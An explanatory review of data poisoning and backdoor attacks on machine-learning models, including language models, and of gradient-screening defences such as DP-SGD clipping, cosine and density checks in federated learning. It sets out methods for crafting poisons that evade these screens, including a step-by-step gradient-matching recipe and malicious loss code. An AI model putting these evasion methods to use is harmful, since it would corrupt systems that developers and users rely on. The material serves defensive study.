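# Poisoning attacks whose gradients pass for those of benign training data

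## How poisoning works and what a gradient screen checks

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples, or sends in corrupted contributions when several parties train a model together, so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves in a way that serves the attacker. Developers can rarely rule this out by inspection, because they collect more images and text from the open web, users and contractors than anyone can read through. Gradient screening is a family of defences that works during training. It tests gradients, the vectors that determine how each example changes the model, and removes, shrinks or reweights suspicious ones before they take effect. Attackers have responded with poisons and updates whose gradients resemble acceptable ones. How well this works depends on what the screen measures and what it uses for comparison.

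### One training step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example the training code computes a loss, which is high when the network's output is far from the example's label. The gradient g of that loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. For a batch of m examples, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, give the standard step, which in slightly simplified notation is

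θ′ = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. The change from θ to θ′ is the update.

This formula adds the gradients of clean examples and poisons together without distinguishing them. A poison is a training example that an attacker has made or altered to change what the model learns, and its share of the sum can be much larger than its share of the batch. Suppose a model has learned its task fairly well, so that each of 99 clean examples has a gradient of length 0.1, while a single poison has a gradient of length 5. Even if all the clean gradients point the same way, their sum has length 9.9, and a poison gradient pointing the opposite way cancels about half of it. If the poison gradient is at a right angle to the clean ones instead, it moves the parameters in a direction to which the clean examples contribute nothing. These numbers are invented,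 but in experiments on clothing images, Hong and colleagues found that poison gradients were longer than clean ones, and that the gap grew when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean images.

Training also repeats the step thousands of times, so small pushes accumulate and a few poisons can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred of these documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). In a related experiment, the attack needed more poisons when each batch held a larger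 share of them. The researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so crowding the poisons into fewer steps wastes some of them.

### What attackers want, and why accuracy tests miss it

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the model's answer for only one input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker slightly changes a small part of the training images so that the system will pass one particular bag as safe. The bag is the target, and "safe" is the adversarial label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants the target to receive.

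A backdoor attack tries to make a model behave a certain way only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack that added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. The gibberish phrase in the language-model experiment is also a trigger.

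An availability attack, which some authors call indiscriminate, lowers a model's accuracy on inputs of every kind until the model is useless. The crude method is to mislabel a large number of training examples. NIST notes that these attacks are usually detectable because they cause a large drop in standard measures such as accuracy, precision and recall.

Targeted attacks cause no such drop. Developers normally judge a finished model by its accuracy on validation data, examples held back from training. If the validation set has 10,000 images, one more error changes the score by only 0.01 percentage points, and the set is very unlikely to include the attacker's bag. The rest of the model's behaviour can stay intact because deep networks have spare capacity. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), they can memorise poisoned examples without getting much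 worse on benign ones. The poisons may even help the model learn their own class. In a clean-label attack, each one keeps a label that still looks correct to a human, so a slightly altered photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", still provides most of the useful information in the original.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors for a similar reason, since their inputs do not contain the trigger. Inputs that resemble the trigger may not reveal a backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tried inputs with strings similar to their trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally.

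An older defence, RONI, applied the accuracy test to training examples one at a time and discarded any that made the model less accurate. Hong and colleagues recount that it stopped some indiscriminate attacks but failed against a targeted one, because it could detect only poisons that reduced accuracy.

Defenders look at gradients mainly because an attacker who can only supply data changes the parameters through the gradients of that data. A defender can examine those gradients before the update is made, without guessing which input would later expose the problem. But it is hard to decide what a wrong gradient looks like.

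### Supplying data and submitting updates

An attacker who can only supply data cannot set gradients directly. The victim's code computes them, at parameter values that keep changing and on randomly drawn batches. In the luggage scenario, the attacker also does not know the network's starting parameters, and must keep every altered image close to its original so that a human reviewer will still label it correctly. Such an attacker can produce only the gradients of plausible examples, though in a network with millions of parameters many different gradients are still possible.

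The restriction does not always apply in federated learning, where many clients compute updates on their own data and a server combines them without seeing the data. A client under the attacker's control can train honestly on poisoned examples, or it can skip training and send any list of numbers. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a simple attack in which the client computes an honest update, reverses its sign and multiplies it by a constant. In other attacks it describes, the attacker has more access and reads the honest clients' updates before composing a malicious one to fit among them. Data poisoning means manipulating training examples, and model poisoning means crafting updates directly.

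Because of this difference, a test that stops every poison an attacker could make out of photographs may still let through a vector that no photograph would generate. Servers in federated learning often use robust aggregation, which combines updates using rules meant to tolerate some malicious clients. NIST warns that a motivated attacker can get past such rules by building them into the attack as constraints. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

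### Norm, direction, distance and density

Most screens test one or more of four quantities. The same tests apply to the gradient of a single example and to a client's whole update.

The norm of a gradient g, written ‖g‖, is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures how strongly the gradient changes the model's parameters, regardless of direction. A limit on the norm stops one contribution from dominating the sum, as the poison of length 5 did above.

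Direction is a matter of angles, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by both norms removes the effect of length, so the result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) therefore recommends the measure against attacks that keep the norm normal and change the direction. Reversing an honest update, for example, leaves its norm unchanged but lowers its cosine similarity to the original to −1. The measure can't detect a change in length alone, since an honest update multiplied by ten still has a cosine similarity of 1 to the original.

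Distance combines the two. The Euclidean distance between u and v satisfies

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos(u, v)

so it grows when lengths differ and when directions differ. Krum, a well-known robust aggregation rule, relies on such distances between client updates. But honest updates are some way apart too, since clients hold different data. If each of d parameters varies independently among honest clients with standard deviation σ, the expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ², as *Secure-CHG* (2026) works out. With a million parameters and σ = 0.001, that comes to 2. Now take a malicious update that equals the honest average plus a shift of length 1. Its expected squared distance from an honest update is also 2. The honest variation, however, is spread thinly over a million parameters, while the attacker can put the entire shift into one harmful direction, where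 it is a thousand times the normal variation. The distance test adds everything up and cannot tell the two apart.

The local density around a client's update depends on how close its nearest neighbours are, not on its distance from the overall average. A client with unusual but honest data may be far from the average and still have several similar clients nearby, whereas an update in the gap between two groups can be close to the average and have no near neighbours. *LoMar* (2022) estimates the density around each client's update from its nearest neighbours. A common alternative is the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) applies this factor to differences in how client models represent their inputs. The factor is close to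 1 for honest clients in a dense neighbourhood and above 1 for malicious ones, but the paper finds a fixed cut-off unreliable because the right value depends on how varied the clients' data is and on the proportion of attackers.

None of these quantities has a natural cutoff. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) expects honest participants' gradients to have similar lengths and directions, but acknowledges that the line between honest and malicious gradients is not always clear. It therefore cuts each gradient into fragments and looks for differences that add up across them.

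### What the screen compares with

A screen can assess direction, distance and density only by comparison, and even a norm is large only relative to other norms. A screen's reference consists of the gradients, updates or data it uses for that comparison.

In federated learning, the easiest reference to obtain is the other participants' updates. In the protocol from *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), for example, the server adds up all the updates, computes the cosine similarity of each one to the sum, and drops those below a threshold. Malicious clients also contribute to the sum, so the reference becomes less reliable as their share grows, and the protocol assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious. It also hides which updates the server rejected, partly so that attackers cannot use this feedback to craft updates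 that only just pass. *GShield* (2025) instead builds its reference during an initial phase that it treats as trusted. It finds the largest dense cluster of updates, presumes it benign, and records the mean and variance of the similarity scores for later comparison. When one organisation trains a model by itself, the other training examples can serve as the reference.

A defender who cannot assume that most clients are honest can collect a small trusted dataset, compute a gradient or update on it, and compare the clients' submissions with the result. FLTrust is the best-known example. This method depends on the trusted examples being representative of the data that honest clients hold.

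With language models, a defender can also write examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, such as refusing or answering a dangerous request, and compute the gradients that would teach the model each one. Comparing an update with these gradients shows whether it pushes the model toward unsafe answers, while comparing it with other clients' updates shows only whether it is common, and a common update can still be harmful. However, the defender must think of the relevant behaviour in advance, and a list of dangerous requests would be little help in detecting a poison that makes one bag look safe to a scanner.

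### Imitating the target or imitating benign gradients

The phrase "gradients that look right" can mean that a poison imitates the gradient of the attacker's target or that it imitates benign gradients.

Gradient matching causes harm by imitating the gradient of a target. The direct way to make a scanner pass a bag would be to put an image of the bag into the training set with the label "safe". An attacker who cannot do that can still look for innocent-looking images whose summed gradient points in the same direction as the mislabelled bag's gradient. Each training step that lowers the loss on these poisons should then also lower the loss on the bag with its wrong label. The objective that Geiping and colleagues minimise rewards only agreement between the poisons' summed gradient and the target's. It includes no clean examples and no term for resemblance to ordinary training.

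Imitating benign gradients is a way of escaping detection, and an attacker has to pay for it. One federated attack in the survey by Zhang and colleagues makes the price explicit. The malicious client minimises

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

where L_class rewards success at the attacker's task, L_ano penalises whatever would look anomalous to the server (cosine distance, for instance), and α sets how much success the attacker gives up for concealment. Against attacks like this the direction test weakens badly: *FLAegis* (2025) cites studies in which cosine similarity gave similar values for honest and malicious clients once the attackers had copied benign directions.

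A poison whose gradient matches the target's does not necessarily have a gradient like those of benign data, and the two goals can conflict. When Geiping and colleagues trained a network on clean data, its gradients came to point away from the gradient of the mislabelled target, so ordinary training made the attacker's error less likely. A poison that matches the target closely may therefore need a gradient unlike those of normal examples. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) report this in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, where the poisons responsible for an attack's success moved away from their own class during training and ended up with isolated gradients.

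The same sort of poison can still look normal in feature space, the network's internal representation of its inputs. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were distributed much like clean images there, and filters that worked in that space did little better than guessing. Whether a gradient-matched poison passes for benign is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can depend on the space the defender examines.

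## Limiting the size of every gradient: the gradient shaping experiments

A defender who cannot tell which gradients come from poisons can still limit how much any one gradient changes the model. Hong and colleagues call this gradient shaping. The training code treats every example's gradient alike and rejects none, because some poisons resemble clean data too closely for a filter to find. The method still assumes that poisons generally produce longer gradients than clean examples do, and that these gradients point in a different direction. If an attacker can make poisons without these differences, shaping should be much less effective.

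### How Hong and colleagues measured the two marks

The measurements used FashionMNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The researchers made one kind of poison by laying a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress and keeping the label "dress". A ratio α set how strongly the coat showed through. They made the other kind by putting a white square, 1 to 14 pixels wide, in the corner of images from any class and labelling the result "coat", much as BadNets did.

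The researchers added 100 blended images to 10,800 clean images of dresses and coats and trained a linear model from scratch. They also retrained a small neural network that had already learned all ten classes, once with the blended images and once with patched images numbering 1% of the training set. For each epoch (one pass through the data), they averaged the poison gradients and the clean gradients separately, then computed the ratio of the two averages' norms and the cosine similarity between them.

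The blended images' gradients were longer than the clean ones and had a negative cosine with them, so the poisons pushed the parameters against the clean data. In the retrained network, the cosine moved towards −1 as α approached 1. At α = 1 the poison is a coat labelled "dress", which contradicts the label on every clean coat. At α = 0.1 the image is still mostly a correctly labelled dress, and in the linear model the measurements fluctuated much more from epoch to epoch.

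The patched images started out with longer gradients too, but the differences faded, and by the end of retraining both the norm ratio and the cosine had moved close to zero. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the network learning a new feature, the white square, with little disturbance to the features it already used. Clean images have no white square, so their gradients do little to strengthen or weaken that feature.

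A cosine of zero is a difference in orientation, but it is weak evidence of an attack. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the gradient of a rare but benign example could easily have a cosine near zero too.

There is therefore little evidence that all poisoning attacks share these gradient differences. Hong and colleagues list the differences they would expect from nine published attacks, but they ran only two of those attacks. For the targeted attacks, they list the difference in orientation as "unstable / high". Two later surveys, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) and *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025), repeat the claim with fewer qualifications, describing differences in magnitude and direction as a general property of poisoned data.

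### DP-SGD, step by step

To shape gradients, Hong and colleagues borrowed a tool from privacy research, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Its original purpose is to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. That requires a limit on how much one record can change the model, which is also what a defender against poisoning wants. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out the procedure for each training step:

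1. Draw a random batch and compute the gradient g of each example separately.
2. Multiply each gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖), where C is the clipping norm. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise to every entry, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Move the parameters against the result, as in ordinary training.

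Clipping changes the length of a gradient but not its direction, so any effect on direction must come from the noise. Hong and colleagues expected the noise to keep the gradients of several poisons from aligning, but it perturbs the clean gradients just as much. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains that C is also hard to choose, because a large C clips little and adds more noise, while a very small C distorts the gradients and hinders training.

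With enough noise, DP-SGD guarantees a limit on how much each training example can affect the outcome. In the simplest form of this guarantee, changing one example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For k examples, the factor is e^(kε). Jagielski and colleagues mention ε = 2 as a fairly common choice. At that value, one poison could make a given outcome up to about 7 times as likely. Five poisons could make it up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee provides almost no protection against them.

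Hong and colleagues looked for settings that weakened attacks with little loss of accuracy, regardless of how much privacy those settings gave. Because they did not rely on the guarantee, their results show only how well the defence worked against the attacks they tried. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes a "massive gap" between the theoretical guarantees and how well such defences work in practice, and leaves open whether the theory is too pessimistic or the attacks are too weak.

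### Results against attacks on overall accuracy

The first tests used the linear model for dresses and coats, trained with a DP version of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Hong and colleagues measured the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the clean model's accuracy. When they added poisons with randomly flipped labels, equal to 40% of the clean data, the drop was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with a clipping norm of 4.0. The attack was therefore weak even without a defence. The improvement came from clipping alone, and adding noise made the result worse.

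Clipping did not stop a stronger attack by Steinhardt and co-authors. Clipping norms between 4.0 and 8.0 brought no improvement, and a norm of 2.0 increased the drop from 0.178 to 0.217. Hong and colleagues found that the 4,320 poisons were 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. The model fitted these first and then adjusted only slightly to the clean data. Clipping caps the gradient of each copy, but thousands of identical gradients still add up in the same direction. The ratio of poison to clean gradient norms rose under clipping, from 2.497 to 3.645.

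Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a developer could remove nearly all of it by deleting duplicate images. But the attack does show that limiting the size of each example's gradient doesn't prevent a large combined effect from many examples whose gradients point in similar directions.

### Results against targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, they used a clean-label method by Shafahi and co-authors, which creates poisons that the network represents in nearly the same way as the target. They picked 100 targets, prepared up to 100 candidate poisons for each, and retrained an already trained model on data that included the poisons. In the single-poison version, an attack counted as a success if any one candidate, used alone, made the model misclassify the target.

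Without a defence, a single poison succeeded for 46.58% of targets on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, and for 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives the results with DP-SGD.

| Poisons used together | Model and data | Setting | Attack success rate | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Linear model, shopping records | C = 0.1 | 9.33% | under 0.1 |
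| One | Small network, clothing | C = 1.0 | 1.33% | 0.04 |
| One | Convolutional network, photographs | C = 0.1 | 21.00% | 0.48 |
| One | Convolutional network, photographs | clipping and σ = 0.4 | 21.21% | 0.15 |
| Several | Linear model, shopping records | C = 0.1 | over 94% | 0.011 |
| Several | Linear model, shopping records | C = 4.0, σ = 0.4 | 7.14% | 0.748 |
| Several | Small network, shopping records | C = 4.0, σ = 1.0 | 0% | 0.612 |

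DP-SGD worked about as intended against a poison aimed at one target in the shopping records. The attack succeeded under ordinary training, where the poison gradients were on average 7.46 times as long as the clean ones, and failed under DP-SGD, where they were 1.14 times as long. On the photographs, though, clipping alone reduced the model's accuracy by almost half.

Several poisons together overcame clipping. Each batch then contained more than one of them, and their clipped gradients pointed the same way and added up, as the gradients of the copied coats did. Tighter clipping raised the average number of poisons needed for a success from 1.08 at C = 8.0 to 5.43 at C = 0.1. Only heavy noise lowered the success rate, and it also reduced the models' accuracy by more than 60%.

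Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to the fact that DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise while clean gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient norm of the previous epoch. This would give up the privacy guarantee, and they did not implement it.

The researchers also tested what happens when a developer starts from someone else's model. They trained the linear model with DP-SGD, then retrained it on poisoned data in the ordinary way. A single poison succeeded for 16.67% of targets. Attacks using several poisons still succeeded every time, but they needed 3.47 poisons on average, compared with 1.79 when the starting model had been trained normally.

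### Attacks that need less gradient

The two published attacks in these experiments were older than the defence, and their designers had no reason to keep gradients small. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) urge researchers who propose a defence to test it against adaptive attacks. They did not include gradient shaping among the five defences they tested, but other researchers developed attacks that are relevant to it.

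Jagielski and colleagues designed a backdoor attack to withstand clipping. An ordinary backdoor attack on a linear classifier gains strength by making the model's error on the poison large, which lengthens the gradient, and clipping cancels that gain. Their attack finds the direction in which the clean inputs vary least. It places the poison along that direction, gives it about the same norm as ordinary data and assigns it the label that the model finds least likely. Since clean data hardly moves the model in that direction, even a short gradient has a detectable effect. The poison's gradients differ more in direction from those of clean data, so a test of direction might catch them, but limiting their length does little to stop the attack.

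To audit privacy, the researchers measured how reliably they could tell a poisoned model from a clean one, rather than an attack success rate. With fixed starting parameters and no noise, they made no errors on a two-class version of FashionMNIST at any of the three clipping norms they tried. Random starting parameters made the poisoned models much harder to identify, and smaller clipping norms then made them harder still.

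Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, tried to shorten the poison gradients through the labels. A normal label puts probability 1 on a single class. Theirs puts a chosen confidence c on the attacker's class and spreads the rest evenly over the other N − 1 classes:

softened label = normal label · (cN − 1)/(N − 1) + (1 − c)/(N − 1)

With ten classes and c = 0.4, the attacker's class gets 0.4 and each of the others about 0.067. The attacker's class still has the highest probability, so the backdoor can still determine the prediction, but the model has to change less to fit the label. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output layer is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the model gives a patched dress a probability of 1 of being a dress, that difference has length 1.41 for a normal "coat" label and 1.03 for the softened one. Softening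 therefore reduces the initial gradient at the output layer by only about a quarter, though training on the softened label also ends sooner.

Ali and colleagues put softened labels on 600 poisons, about 1% of FashionMNIST, and trained a small fully connected network with clipping norm 4.0 and noise 0.01. The backdoor worked 63% of the time, compared with 10–20% with normal labels. However, success rates fluctuated between epochs, and normal labels did better on a convolutional network. They think the shorter gradients from softened labels fell below the clipping norm in the fully connected network but were obscured by the noise in the convolutional one. They did not base either explanation on measurements of the gradients. The method also requires a victim who accepts probabilities as labels, which a pipeline that records one class per image would not do.

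In federated learning, the server can clip whole client updates. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes experiments by Sun and co-authors in which clipping and noise weakened attacks that multiply a malicious update until it overwrites the shared model, which requires large updates. Neurotoxin, an attack described in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), concentrates the backdoor on parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that it survives later rounds. This resembles Jagielski and colleagues' idea of pushing the model where clean data does not. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) reports a backdoor that stayed effective under gradient clipping in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different information about the same individuals.

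### When every gradient carries the backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, defeated gradient shaping without making poison gradients look benign. Their attacker never touches the training data and sees neither the data nor the finished model. He slips malicious code into the part of a software library that computes the loss. As training runs, this code copies inputs from the batch, adds the trigger, and returns a combined loss:

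L = α₀ · L_main + α₁ · L_backdoor

The code chooses the two weights during training so that the model learns both tasks.

Gradient shaping relies on backdoored examples being a minority, so that capping the size of each gradient limits their influence. In this attack, the backdoor loss enters every batch, so each gradient that DP-SGD clips already contains a push towards the backdoor and no clean majority remains. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on ImageNet photographs, using a pixel pattern meant to make the model answer "hen". A clipping norm of 10 and noise of 0.05 stopped ordinary poisoning of 1% of the data. Under the same settings, the altered loss gave 99.15% accuracy on the backdoor task, while accuracy on the main task stayed at 66%.

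An attacker who can edit the training code has far more power than one who can only contribute images, so the result is only weak evidence about data poisoning alone. The authors expect gradient shaping to do better against a version of their attack that alters only some of the batches.

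## Feature collision and gradient matching

Hong and colleagues used a clean-label method called feature collision for their targeted attacks on DP-SGD. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. It works well when a developer reuses a trained network, but it largely fails when the developer trains a deep network from scratch. Geiping and colleagues developed gradient matching, which also works in this harder case.

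### Colliding with the target in feature space

Most layers of a classification network form a feature extractor φ, which turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features. A final linear layer converts the features into a score for each class.

Shafahi and colleagues begin with a base image b from the class that the attacker wants the target t to join. They then look for an image x that minimises

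‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

The first term falls as the features of x approach those of the target t. The second keeps the pixels of x close to those of b, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The search alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features closer to those of t and moving the pixels part of the way back towards b. If b is a dog and t is a fish, the result still looks like a dog, so a human reviewer labels it "dog", but the network gives it the features of a fish.

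Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing network to a new task. They took a large network trained on ImageNet, froze its feature extractor and retrained only the final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean images and one poison. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class, while average accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2%. However, the conditions were favourable because the final layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. The researchers note that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

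Retraining every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network made the attack much harder. Before retraining, a poisoned frog had nearly the same features as the target, an airplane. Afterwards, its features were again similar to those of other frogs, and the network still classified the airplane correctly. Training on the label "frog" had corrected the flaw in the early layers that let a few altered pixels give a frog the features of an airplane.

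Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base images and overlaid each with a copy of the target at 30% opacity, to keep the poisons and the target close in feature space. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the adversarial label was "dog". The overlay makes the attack easier to notice, especially for a reviewer who sees several of the poisons side by side.

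### Surrounding the target instead of copying it

A poison that collides with the target in one feature extractor may not do so in another. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network has to craft the poisons on substitute networks and hope they also work on the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that feature collision tends to fail in this situation. Forcing a poison to collide with the target in many networks at once also left visible traces of the target, such as a fish's tail in poisons made from pictures of hooks.

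Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, uses several poisons x₁ to xₖ and asks only that the target's features be a weighted average of theirs:

φ(t) = c₁ φ(x₁) + … + cₖ φ(xₖ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and the cⱼ adding up to 1

Any linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label must also give the target that label, because the region where it assigns a given label is convex. If that region contains the poisons, it also contains every weighted average of them, including the target. The individual poisons can be much farther from the target than in a feature collision, and they show almost no trace of the target.

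Zhu and colleagues used five poisoned images of ships to make a fine-tuned network classify a frog as a ship. When the feature extractor was frozen, feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each of eight network architectures, while their polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of them. When they retrained all the layers, poisons built only on the last layer's features almost never worked. Applying the polytope condition at several depths of the network raised the success rate above 60% on architectures the attacker had used as substitutes.

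In the polytope search, nothing pushes the target further in once it lies just inside the region that the poisons enclose, so a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore fixed all the weights at 1/k, so that the average of the poisons' features lands on the target. This attack succeeded 7.44% more often on average with a frozen extractor and 26.75% more often when the victim retrained all the layers of an existing network. It was also at least 11 times as fast, because it did not have to search for the weights.

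### Why equal features give equal gradients

These attacks never mention gradients, but at the final layer they control them. Let W be the weights of that layer, so that the class scores are Wφ(x), plus a constant for each class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p, and the usual cross-entropy loss for an image with label y is −log p_y. Its derivative with respect to the scores is p − e_y, where e_y is the vector with 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Because the scores depend on W through Wφ(x), the gradient for the weights is

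∂loss/∂W = (p − e_y) φ(x)ᵀ

This formula depends on the image only through φ(x), since p depends only on φ(x) and the final layer's parameters. A poison with the target's features and the adversarial label therefore has exactly the same last-layer gradient as the target with that label. This is true for every value of W, so if the developer freezes the extractor, the gradients match at every step of training, and adding the poison has the same effect as adding the mislabelled target.

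If the network predicts similar class probabilities for all k poisons, their gradients sum to roughly k(p − e_y) times the transpose of their average features. Aghakhani and colleagues place that average on the target's features, which makes the summed gradient point in nearly the same direction as the target's gradient. Yang and colleagues likewise describe such attacks as implicitly aligning the gradients.

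The formula also shows why a collided poison may not look benign. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives an ordinary dog a probability of 0.99 of being a dog. Then p − e_y has entries of 0.01 and −0.01. A poisoned dog with the features of a fish gets a probability of 0.99 of being a fish, so its entries are 0.99 and −0.99. If the two feature vectors are equally long, the poison's gradient is 99 times as long as the ordinary dog's. In a screen that compares it with other dogs, this poison would look much like a mislabelled fish. Hong and colleagues measured a difference in the same direction in their single-poison attacks.

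In the layers below, equal features are not enough. By the chain rule, the gradient for the extractor's parameters is

J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ (p − e_y)

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the features with respect to those parameters. J depends on the image itself, and two images with equal features can have different derivatives. The feature-collision objective does nothing to control this part of the gradient, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment it was the changes to the early layers that moved the poisoned frog back among the frogs.

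### Matching the gradient of every layer

The attacker's full problem has two levels. Let Δᵢ be the change to training image xᵢ, and let F be the network:

choose Δ to minimise loss(F(t; θ(Δ)), adversarial label)

where θ(Δ) minimises the average of loss(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over all N training images

The attacker may alter only P of the N images and may change each pixel value by at most ε on a scale of 0 to 255. The lower level of the optimization problem is the victim's entire training run, so an attacker solving the problem directly would have to differentiate through that run every time they adjusted the pixels, which is impractical for a deep network.

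*MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the lower-level training problem by differentiating through a few training steps, and it was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. The attack repeats this calculation across many partly trained networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it requires nearly 9,000 passes through the training data with 24 networks.

Their own method avoids simulating training, because the poisons only have to imitate the gradient of the mislabelled target. Matching its length at every stage of training is not feasible, because gradient lengths change dramatically as a model learns, so the method matches only the direction:

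B(Δ) = 1 − cos(∇L_adv(θ), Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ))

Here L_adv is the loss on the target with its adversarial label, L is the ordinary loss on one image, and the sum runs over the P poisons. The gradients are taken with respect to the parameters of every layer. B is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

To make a set of poisons, the attacker:

1. trains a clean network, or downloads one, and keeps its parameters θ fixed;
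2. picks P training images that already carry the adversarial label;
3. adds a small random change to each;
4. shifts, crops and possibly flips each image at random, as developers do during training, and computes B;
5. moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers B, undoes anything beyond the limit ε, and repeats this 250 times;
6. starts again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keeps the set with the lowest B.

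The attacker needs one trained network and the images they will alter, but not the rest of the training set. In the main experiments, the attacker also knew the victim's architecture.

Geiping and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test which parts of the recipe mattered. The success rate was 32.5% when the victim shifted and flipped the training images and the attacker ignored this. Including the same transformations in step 4 raised it to 91.25%. The success rate fell to 40% with 50 steps instead of 250, and to 61.25% when the objective measured the Euclidean distance between gradients instead of the angle. The Euclidean version did better in very narrow networks.

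### Why a matched direction should lower the attacker's loss

The paper's theoretical argument concerns a victim who trains by plain gradient descent. Let a be the gradient of the attacker's loss and g the gradient of the whole training set, clean images and poisons together. The victim moves the parameters by −αg, where α is the step size. If K bounds how fast a can change as the parameters move, then

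L_adv(θ − αg) ≤ L_adv(θ) − α ‖a‖ ‖g‖ cos(a, g) + α²K ‖g‖²

The middle term is the attacker's gain when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The last term allows for the step being so long that it overshoots. The gain is larger, and the attacker's loss falls, when

αK < cos(a, g) · ‖a‖ / ‖g‖

The proposition as Geiping and colleagues state it has this ratio of norms upside down, but their proof gives the form shown here.

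The second part of the proposition assumes that the condition keeps holding with some margin and that, from some step onwards, the cosine stays above a fixed positive number. The length of a, the gradient of the attacker's loss, then shrinks to zero, so the victim converges to a stationary point of that loss without ever computing it. The proposition does not guarantee that the model gives the target the adversarial label at that point.

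A larger problem is that the attack does not fully enforce the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that g, the gradient of all the data, agrees with a. The attack aligns only the poisons' part of g, and the clean images' gradients may point the other way. The theorem also assumes that the agreement lasts throughout training, but the attacker optimises it at a single setting of the parameters. With unlimited pixel changes, the attacker could turn a poison into a copy of the target, whose gradient would match a at every setting, but small changes do not guarantee this.

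The evidence that gradient alignment lasts through training is experimental. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. They measured the cosine between the gradient of each batch and the gradient of the mislabelled target. The average was positive in both networks early in training, but later stayed positive only in the poisoned one. They consider the sign more important than the size because many batches contain at most one poisoned image.

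### How few poisons can tip the balance

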